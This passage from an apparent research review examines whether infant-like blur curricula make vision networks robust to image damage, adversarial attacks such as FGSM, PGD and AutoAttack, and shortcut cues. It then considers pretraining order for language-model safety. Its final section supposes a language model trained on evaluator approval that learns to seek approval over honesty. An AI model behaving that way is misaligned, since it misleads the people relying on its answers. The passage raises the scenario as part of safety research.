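where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s were 0.5 points, confirming Raj and Gandhi's 0.44-point difference would take about 21 runs of each schedule. The much larger differences in Cai and colleagues' experiments would need only a few, provided that none of the runs failed.

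The tests should cover clean accuracy, shape bias and damaged images, with the four blur corruptions scored separately. If the staged networks beat the shuffled ones, gradual improvement would have a lasting benefit. If the staged and shuffled networks did equally well and both beat the spread networks, degraded images would need to come early but not in any particular order. If the spread networks did best, the mix would matter more than the order, and ordinary augmentation would be a better choice for engineers.

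A second set of runs should replace the clear images at the end of training with images that match Jang and Tong's estimate of everyday adult vision, which is mostly clear with some mild blur. This would test the claim about infants more fairly. Running both sets with labels and again with SimCLR would also show whether order matters more in self-supervised learning or whether the shuffled batches in earlier experiments only made it seem to.

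## How much protection against adversarial attacks?

Lu and colleagues and Raj and Gandhi both found some protection, but only against weak attacks. They attacked their main staged networks but not the shuffled or constantly blurred networks they used as controls, so their results can show whether staged training as a whole protects a network, but not whether the order of the images contributes.

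### How attackers compute their changes

Attackers use the same calculus as training but apply it to the pixels instead of the weights. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the picture, J is the network's error on it, and ∇ₓJ is the slope of that error with respect to each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope, so every value moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the error.

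Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's score is a weighted sum of these values and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 0.001 in the worst direction changes the score by about 1.5. If the directions are random, the score typically changes by only about 0.004, because most of the effects cancel out.

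Real networks are not simple sums, so the slope changes as the picture does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the slope each time:

x_(t+1) = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_t))]

The step size is α, and Π pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights.

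The main defense, adversarial training, runs an attack like this on the training pictures and trains the network on the results. It looks for the weights that minimize

average over pictures of [ max J(x + δ), with every change in δ at most ε ]

An attack with ten steps adds ten rounds of slope calculations to every training step, so training takes roughly 11 times as long. The defense can also reduce accuracy on pictures that haven't been attacked. In Yin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 96% to 87% on clean pictures and from 90% to 73% on foggy ones.

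### The developmental diet under very small attacks

Lu and colleagues attacked a standard network and one trained with B, the balanced version of their developmental visual diet, averaging over three training runs of each. At the strongest attack setting they tried, the diet raised accuracy from 17% to 40% under FGSM and from 11% to 39% under PGD. The gain was similar, from 13% to 32%, under a third attack, which limits the total size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel.

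These are large gains, but the strongest setting for FGSM and PGD was ε = 0.001. On the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one gray level. A common limit in ImageNet tests is 4/255, or four gray levels, about 16 times larger. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would erase the attack, because these files store whole gray levels and every value would round back to the original.

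The diet's 39% accuracy at this setting doesn't show how well it protects against larger changes. The diet could produce gains like these by only doubling or tripling the change needed to fool a network, which would still leave the network almost defenseless at 4/255. Jang and Tong used the same limit of 0.001 for their blur-trained networks, whose average accuracy rose by only six points, so the diet may well protect better than blur alone. In single runs, Lu and colleagues found that contrast filtering gave more protection than acuity or color filtering, and that all three together gave the most. Protection also increased from P, the version that favors ordinary accuracy, to B and then to S, which favors shape.

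The diet also helped against what the researchers call black-box attacks, but these were random noise, so the results belong with the tests on damaged pictures. In a real black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights but can still search for a harmful change. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes methods that need only the network's final decision for each submitted picture. Random noise involves no search, so it has to be much larger to do damage. If the noise strength of 100 in the study is the total size of the change, a typical value in a picture 224 pixels wide would shift by about 66 gray levels, which anyone would notice. Accuracy on such noise was about 50% higher with the diet, and about three times as high when the noise turned scattered pixels black or white.

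### The comparison with adversarial training

Lu and colleagues also trained networks against PGD attacks, with ε set to 0.001, 1/255 or 4/255. These networks resisted the white-box attacks well but did worse on random noise than networks trained with the diet. B, which was trained with the diet, was about twice as accurate as they were on black-and-white pixel noise. It also matched or beat them on most everyday image damage, though not on file compression. Training against PGD attacks took 4.62 times as much computing time as training with the diet.

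The researchers call the diet a competitive alternative to adversarial training, which is fair for noise and everyday damage. For attacks, they compared the networks only up to ε = 0.001, although two of the adversarially trained networks had been trained against larger changes. An engineer who needs protection at 4/255 can't tell from these tests how the networks compare there. The time saved also depends on the form of adversarial training used for comparison, because training with a single attack step takes only about twice as long as standard training.

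### The acuity curriculum at two gray levels

Raj and Gandhi used PGD at ε = 2/255, about eight times the limit in the diet study. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reported the attack success rate, the share of attacks that caused the network to make a mistake. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Training | Clean error | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.43% | 54.31% |
| Acuity curriculum | 6.63% | 50.37% |
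| Smoothing the network's internal signals | 5.79% | 46.23% |
| MixUp | 4.40% | 68.01% |
| MixUp and curriculum | 5.68% | 57.89% |
| AutoAugment | 4.78% | 52.82% |
| AutoAugment and curriculum | 6.07% | 45.79% |
| Adversarial training | 6.24% | 21.01% |
| Adversarial training and curriculum | 9.01% | 21.36% |

The curriculum alone lowered the attacks' success rate by four points. The gain is smaller when ordinary mistakes also count. Assuming the success rate covers only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, as is usual, accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 46.3%. Raj and Gandhi do not report how much these figures vary between runs.

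Smoothing the network's internal signals protected better against the attack, even though it made the network worse on damaged pictures. A method's success with noise and blur therefore does not reliably predict how well it will resist an attack. The curriculum helped most when combined with MixUp, which had made the network easier to attack, but the combination was still more vulnerable than standard training.

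Adversarial training cut the attacks' success rate by more than half, and adding the curriculum brought no further protection. The combination also raised error on clean pictures by almost three points, so by the same calculation accuracy under attack fell from 74.1% to 71.6%. Adversarial training alone beat the curriculum alone on clean, damaged and attacked pictures. This differs from Yin and colleagues' results on damaged pictures, perhaps because Raj and Gandhi used a milder form of adversarial training. In Raj and Gandhi's experiment, the curriculum's remaining advantage is that it adds almost nothing to training time.

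### Why a preference for coarse patterns helps only so far

Training on degraded pictures will probably give some protection. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) found that attacks mainly target fine detail, and that standard networks rely on this detail more than robust ones do. Coarse patterns in photographs are much stronger than fine ones, so a small attack changes them less in proportion. If a coarse pattern varies by 50 gray levels and a fine texture by one, a change of two gray levels alters the coarse pattern by 4% but can completely reverse the texture.

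This might also explain why the contrast filter protected best, since a small attack cannot easily overturn the strong patterns the filter leaves in the training pictures. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by measuring the strength of the patterns each network relies on.

But an attacker can target coarse patterns too. If a network blurred every picture at σ = 4 before classifying it, an attack made of stripes that repeat every two pixels would vanish, but stripes that repeat every 20 pixels would keep 45% of their contrast. The attacker wouldn't have to work out which patterns survive, because the slope calculation includes the blur and gives more weight to those patterns.

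Yin and colleagues found the same kind of shift in real networks. Attacks on a standard network were spread evenly over coarse and fine patterns, which made them much finer than photographs. Attacks on an adversarially trained network were concentrated in coarse patterns. The standard network was also vulnerable to patterns of nearly every width, except possibly the very broadest. Yin and colleagues concluded that removing fine detail should not be expected to stop a determined attacker. Several research groups had proposed compressing pictures to remove that detail, and those defenses failed.

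Staged training removes even less information from images than compression does. After training, the network receives full-quality images, so an attacker can still exploit any fine detail the network has learned to use, as well as the coarse patterns it relies on most.

### Defenses that only look strong

PGD needs a useful slope to follow. Some defenses make the slope misleading or reduce it to zero, which stops the attack without removing the network's weaknesses. This can happen by accident, for example when a network is so certain of the right answer that the slope becomes too small for the computer to represent. A component that rounds its input also reduces the slope to zero, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value. An attacker who uses another method may still find a harmful change.

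Researchers discovered that many published defenses had this flaw. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how stronger attacks defeated them, which led to AutoAttack, now a standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026):

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
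- A second version of Auto-PGD that aims for particular wrong answers. Its error formula compares the network's scores in a way that overconfidence does not flatten.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which uses no slopes. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help.

A defense has to withstand all four attacks on the same picture. The same paper cites a 2019 checklist that also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense, and evidence that each attack ran long enough. For a network that rounds its input, an adaptive attack might replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes.

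Neither Lu and colleagues nor Raj and Gandhi report results for AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. The benchmark in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* covers damaged images, silhouettes and depth, but no adversarial attacks.

How robust a network appears can depend on the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AutoAttack with a simpler combination of FGSM and PGD. Two training setups seemed to make networks more robust under the simpler test but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant. AutoAttack reduced nearly every network without a specific defense to less than 10% accuracy. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images can be large enough to detect easily and that its results depend on image size.

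In the developmental diet's favor, its filters operate only during training, so the finished network is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no extra component to block the slopes. The scores are harder to interpret. Repeating the attack steps lowered the standard network's accuracy by six points (17% under FGSM, 11% under PGD) but the diet network's by only one (40% and 39%). The error may rise in almost a straight line for such small changes to a picture, which would make one step nearly as effective as many. Or the slopes around the diet network's pictures may be less useful to an attacker. Square Attack could help distinguish these explanations because it does not use slopes.

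Raj and Gandhi's attack also looks mild, because their undefended standard network withstood nearly half of the attempts. They do not report how many steps PGD took, and a short run would make every network in the table look safer than it is. Both research groups have released their code, so running AutoAttack at a range of strengths would be a fairly easy check.

### Foveated networks and the current state of defenses

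Recent systems are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *INSIGHT* (2025), models that process both images and text lost 40–55% of their accuracy at detecting signs of AI generation under the full AutoAttack. Adversarial training is still the benchmark for new defenses, but some researchers have instead tried to protect models by imitating the structure of the adult eye.

People see sharply only at the center of their gaze, which is called foveation. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) imitates this with R-Blur, which adds a little noise to a picture and then removes more detail and color farther from a chosen point. The point is random during training, while in testing the system uses five points selected by a model of human gaze.

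R-Blur was 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet on attacked and damaged pictures. Under attack, it beat a network with a simulated primary visual cortex by up to 15 points. The evaluation was more thorough than those of staged training. Shah and Raj used Auto-PGD with 25 steps, found that more steps made little difference, and took precautions against misleading gradients. They also showed that R-Blur works with a method that can certify a prediction, guaranteeing that no change to the picture below a certain total size will alter it. Adversarial training still protected better against attacks, but R-Blur was up to seven points more accurate on pictures damaged in other ways.

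R-Blur does not progress from blurry to sharp images as an infant's vision does, and it keeps blurring images after training ends. It therefore supports the rival explanation that vision becomes robust through lifelong blur rather than blur in infancy. Training a network first with a newborn's acuity and then with R-Blur would show whether the early stage adds any robustness.

A newer transformer, described by Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, combines information at several scales and then selects which patches of the picture to process. With a target of processing half the patches, average accuracy over 12 attacks and a random-noise test rose from 26.3% to 33.3%. The table gives accuracy on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, where all the attacks shown used ε = 8/255.

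| Attack | Steps | Standard transformer | Foveated, half the patches | Foveated, a fifth of the patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.9% | 81.9% | 75.4% |
| FGSM | 1 | 40.7% | 49.4% | 59.2% |
| Auto-PGD | 10 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 46.7% |
| FGSM repeated with momentum | 10 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 16.6% |

The version that processes the fewest patches is 46.7% accurate against Auto-PGD but only 16.6% accurate against the last attack, which has the same limit and carries over some of each step's direction to the next. A network is only as robust as its result against the most effective attack, so 16.6% is the better measure, and even that may be too high. The corresponding figure for the version that processes half the patches is 3.1%.

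Auto-PGD should be the stronger method, so its weaker result is a warning sign. Ten steps may have been too few, since the standard transformer shows a similar but smaller gap. The patch selection may also hide slopes that the attacks need, because a yes-or-no choice usually stays the same when a pixel changes slightly. Akkaya and colleagues use a smooth substitute for this choice during training but not when calculating attacks, as an adaptive attack would. The study also did not include Square Attack, which works without the substitute.

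## What the results would mean for safe behavior on unfamiliar inputs

A system generalizes safely if it keeps doing what its designers intended when its inputs differ from its training data. Recognizing damaged photographs is only one part of this. A driving system also has to handle objects it has never encountered, and a language model may interpret an unusual request correctly but still respond in a way its developers didn't want. The experiments on infant vision provide direct evidence about damaged images, less direct evidence about which features a model relies on, and only an analogy for how a language model behaves.

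### Vehicles, robots and medical scans

Some benchmark corruptions resemble conditions on real roads. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 street images for training and testing driving systems, split evenly among fog, night, rain and snow. The table pairs these conditions with the closest tests of infant-inspired training and related methods.

| Condition | Closest test | Result |
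|---|---|---|
| Rain and snow | Simulated rain and snow | The developmental visual diet helped with both. The acuity curriculum helped with snow, but Jang and Tong's blur mixtures did not. |
| Fog | Simulated fog | Blur mixtures did not help. The coarse-to-fine training in *FastDINOv2* did. |
| Night | Changes in brightness and contrast | The acuity curriculum made networks worse, and blur mixtures did not help. |

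Even for rain and snow, the tests only loosely match driving conditions, because they added artificial weather to photographs that mostly show one object, while a driving system has to label every part of a street. Accuracy on damaged pictures also doesn't measure whether a system can flag the parts of the road it can't identify, so that the car can slow down. Researchers can check this with Sakaridis and colleagues' images, which come with maps of the regions where the content is uncertain.

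A network that tolerates blur and noise has no obvious advantage with new objects and rare events, which can appear in sharp images, such as a photograph of an overturned truck in bright sunshine. A classifier with fixed categories also has to choose one of them, even if none fits. Some experiments that used blurred images early in training tested new categories, but the researchers first trained a new classifier on labeled examples, which a self-driving car can't do when it encounters something strange on the road.

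Even where the training helps, it usually costs some accuracy on clean pictures. Raj and Gandhi argue that for many real applications this trade-off is "not only acceptable, but desirable". That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a mistake on a damaged picture costs k times as much as one on a clean picture, the curriculum is worthwhile when the share of damaged pictures, p, satisfies

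p > C / (C + k · B)

where C is the accuracy lost on clean pictures and B is the accuracy gained on damaged ones. For Raj and Gandhi's ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, C is 2.12 points and B is 4.43. With equal costs, the break-even share is 32%. If a mistake in snow costs five times as much, perhaps because cars take longer to stop, the share falls to 9%. A system that reads mostly clear hospital scans might never reach it.

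A few researchers have tried something like staged training outside image classification. *Incremental procedural and sensorimotor learning in cognitive humanoid robots* (2023) describes a robot whose visual acuity rose in steps as it learned to turn its head. The robot received a reward for looking at the most eye-catching point in view and a large penalty for losing its balance. This tests attention rather than recognition in bad conditions. A better test could use the simulated infant described in *MIMo grows!* (2025). Its body and senses mature, and researchers can give it the visual acuity of any age from 1 to 24 months.

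*Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared several orders for training a simulated car on different roads and in different weather. With the right order, the car drove better and learned from fewer examples. But the stages differed in driving conditions, not in how well the car could see.

In medicine, too, researchers have mostly arranged images by difficulty. *Learn like a Pathologist* (2020) describes a tissue classifier trained in four stages, with images grouped by how well pathologists agreed about them. Stages filled at random or based on one pathologist's difficulty ratings did no better than ordinary training. The order of images can therefore matter in medical imaging, but the benefit depended on a good measure of difficulty. The survey *Curriculum Learning* (2021) lists similar work on breast cancer, fractures and glaucoma.

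*Surpassing the Human Accuracy*, cited in *Interpretable Gallbladder Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2025), describes a gallbladder-cancer detector that comes closer to infant-inspired training. Its designers modeled the training order on human visual acuity so that the network would rely less on misleading textures in ultrasound images. Testing it on scans from hospitals and machines not included in its training data would show whether the method also helps with unfamiliar inputs.

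### When a model relies on the wrong cue

Relying on misleading textures is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. A common test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. In training, the background matches the kind of bird 95% of the time, according to *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026). A network can reach 95% accuracy on these pictures by checking for water, but it will then misclassify a duck in a forest. Test pictures won't reveal the problem if their backgrounds match the birds as often as in training.

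Training order could plausibly affect which cue a network adopts. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* found that convolutional networks relied more on color and texture than on shape, even though they could learn shape. It traced this bias to how learning proceeds rather than to the networks' design.

In *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, Cheon and Paik (2025) tested whether an infant-like start helps. They used Colored MNIST, in which the color of a handwritten digit strongly predicts which digit it is, and Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which the kind of image damage strongly predicts the object. They trained one set of networks conventionally and started the other on gray, blurred images that gradually gained color and detail.

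The two methods did about equally well on test images that kept the misleading link. On images that broke it, the networks with the gray and blurred start did significantly better. Their internal activity also reflected the digit or object more than the color or damage. Cheon and Paik's conference abstract gives no figures for these differences, so it does not show how large the benefit was. It also compares staged training only with conventional training, so it does not show whether the order of the stages mattered.

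Their full study, *Gradual sensory maturation promotes abstract representation learning*, adds experiments with people and reports that people and the staged networks resisted misleading cues in similar ways. It calls gradual maturation a key mechanism for learning abstract representations. The similarity is weak evidence that this is true of people, because they could have learned to resist such cues at any time since infancy.

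The Colored MNIST result would be expected if the first phase simply hides the misleading cue. But starting with grayscale images does not always hide color completely. With the usual conversion, a red with RGB values of 200, 50 and 50 becomes a gray of 95, while a blue of 50, 50 and 200 becomes a gray of 67. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes Tinted-CIFAR10, in which every category has its own color tint. If the tints differ in brightness, a network could still use those differences in grayscale, and blur would not remove them either.

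Hiding a fine cue can help. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from chest scans. One hospital treats most of the sick patients, and its scanner leaves faint stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, so the stripes match the diagnosis 95% of the time. Blurring the scans at σ = 4 erases the stripes but leaves 92% of the contrast in lung shadows that repeat every 60 pixels, so the network has to learn from the shadows.

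Suppose the network is 95% accurate by the end of the blurred phase. It gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.95 on 95 of every 100 scans and 0.05 on the other five. Since the push toward each correct answer is 1 minus its probability, the total push is

95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5

A network that starts on clear scans gives each diagnosis a probability of 0.5, so its total error is 100 × 0.5 = 50. When the stripes appear, the staged network has only about a fifth as much error driving it to use them.

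By the same arithmetic, the blurred phase of staged training strengthens the background shortcut in Waterbirds. A lake or forest fills much of the picture and stays visible through the blur, while bill details that repeat every 10 pixels keep only 4% of their contrast. The network therefore learns the background first and reaches 95% accuracy. When the bird becomes clear, the training signal for learning what it looks like is only a fifth as strong as usual. Training on birds with the wrong background still favors using the bird itself, so the network may eventually catch up.

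### Degrading an image or breaking the link

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a misleading cue survives degradation. They overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with ten textures, one for each category, and varied how often the texture matched the object. At 10%, the texture carried no information about the category. They then trained the networks further on pictures whose texture was highly predictive of the category.

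The table shows results on test pictures whose texture and object belonged to different categories. Each cell gives the share of answers that matched the object, then the share that matched the texture.

| Texture matches object in early training | Before further training | After one epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% / 6.8% | 4.7% / 82.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 50% | 15.4% / 55.8% | 0.6% / 98.1% | 0% / 100% |
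| 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 100%, with degraded images | 0% / 98.1% | 0% / 99.8% | 0% / 100% |

Degrading the images hardly reduced reliance on texture, because the texture still predicted the category. Making the texture uninformative helped, but a single epoch of training with a predictive texture erased most of the benefit.

In another test, Park and colleagues held a vision transformer fixed and trained simple classifiers on its output. Two of them scored almost the same on pictures like those each was trained on, with 89.4% for the one trained with 50% matching textures and 89.1% for the one trained on degraded pictures with fully matching textures. But when object and texture conflicted, the first scored 72.5% and the second 3.7%.

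In this harsh test of degradation, classifiers trained on degraded pictures recognized only 12.9% of objects once the researchers removed the texture, barely above the 10% expected by chance. That figure is an average over six fixed networks and a version that used the raw pixels instead. The degradation had evidently hidden the objects more than it hid the texture. In Cheon and Paik's experiment, the gray and blurred phase probably hid the texture more than the objects, which would explain why their networks benefited.

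The early benefit lasted better on a simpler task with four shapes and four textures. A small convolutional network trained normally got 5.6% of the conflicting pictures right, while one that began with random textures got 81.2%. Park and colleagues nevertheless conclude that engineers must keep a misleading cue unreliable throughout training instead of relying on an early phase for lasting protection. The benefit may fade more slowly in practice, because their textures were artificial and real shortcuts are rarely so consistent.

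An engineer has to know that the misleading cue is finer than the intended one to choose blur as a remedy, and an engineer who knows this can often target the cue directly. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes masking the cue in the training images or adding examples that break its link with the label. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) applies a similar masking method in robotics, where researchers have only recently begun to study shortcuts.

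Retraining only the last layer of a network can also work. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a test with colored digits. When color matched the label in fewer than 95% of training examples, this retraining brought accuracy on the hardest group close to that of a network trained without the misleading link. The earlier layers must already have learned the digits' shapes, so the network's reliance on color came mainly from how the last layer used what they had learned.

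Fine detail may not have to be hidden at the start of training, either. *Refining Context-Entangled Content Segmentation via Curriculum Selection and Anti-Curriculum Promotion* (2026) describes networks that learn to outline objects that are hard to separate from their surroundings. Fine detail fades late in their training, and the study reports greater robustness and less reliance on texture.

### Training order in language models

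Researchers have tested whether training in a childlike order helps language models. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

In the 2023 round, the most common approach was some form of curriculum, which 13 teams (42%) tried. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that curricula did not tend to produce high scores, although one such model did well. The competition tested language ability rather than safe behavior, and the teams differed in much besides the order of their text, so it was not a controlled experiment.

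In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied safety more directly. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, or word pieces. One model received safety material from the start, another after 20% of training, and a third after 60%. The second and third trained only on safe text until then. A fourth trained on safe text throughout.

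The safety material included harmful passages, rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request. One version also inserted a special marker into harmful text. SafeBeam, a cautious way of generating answers, relies on this marker. It keeps ten candidate answers in progress and discards the half most likely to produce the marker next. The table shows which start time gave the safest results.

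| Test | Standard generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on math problems | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack by optimized text added to requests | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

A delayed start is the closest parallel to infant-inspired training, because the model is trained first on a restricted version of its data and later on the rest. With standard generation, this often helped. But a model trained only on the restricted data was the least safe of all after pretraining, and SafeBeam usually worked best with no restricted phase.

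The experiment varied the amount of safety material as well as its timing, because a model that starts receiving it 60% of the way through pretraining has room for only 40% as much as one that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter too, because more material did not consistently make models safer. But if both too little and too much are harmful, a middle amount would work best whenever the model received it. Spreading the same amount evenly over all of pretraining would separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

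### From image filters to values

Early blur can lead a network to learn an object's overall shape before its texture, and the network may then rely on shape in unfamiliar conditions. Extending this result to a model's goals requires several premises that the image experiments can't establish. If those premises hold, a language model that learned broad principles first, such as honesty, might likewise rely on them in situations its training never covered.

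One assumption in applying these results to safe behavior is that some filter can remove the misleading details and leave the principle. For images, we can calculate which patterns a blur will remove. The contrast filter that Lu and colleagues used probably works because the strongest patterns in a photograph tend to show the structure of the scene. Text has no obvious equivalent of those patterns. Sam and colleagues' restricted phase removed harmful topics but did not present a simpler outline of good behavior.

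The argument also assumes that early learning survives later training. The evidence from images is mixed, since colorless filters lasted but tolerance of blurred objects mostly did not. In language models, the effects of start time were still visible after further training on math problems. But Sam and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless further training can erode safe behavior.

Even if what a model learns lasts, it may not control what the model does. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to tell safe from harmful text. The classifiers worked best on models that had received safety material from the start, but models that received it later behaved more safely under standard generation. Evidently, a model can represent the difference between safe and harmful text without necessarily acting on it.

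Failures of perception and failures of values may have different causes. A network that misclassifies a foggy street has failed to identify what is there, while a model with the wrong goal could understand its situation and still act badly. Shortcut learning is a closer parallel to learning the wrong goal. If developers reward a model for honest answers, and evaluators approve of nearly all of those answers, the model could learn to seek approval instead of being honest.

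In that case, beginning with simple examples could make matters worse, because in nearly all of them the honest answer would also be the one the evaluator approves of, just as the waterbirds usually appear with water. Examples in which an honest answer displeases the evaluator would be more useful, as long as developers still reward that answer. If Park and colleagues' results carry over, developers would have to keep using those examples throughout training.
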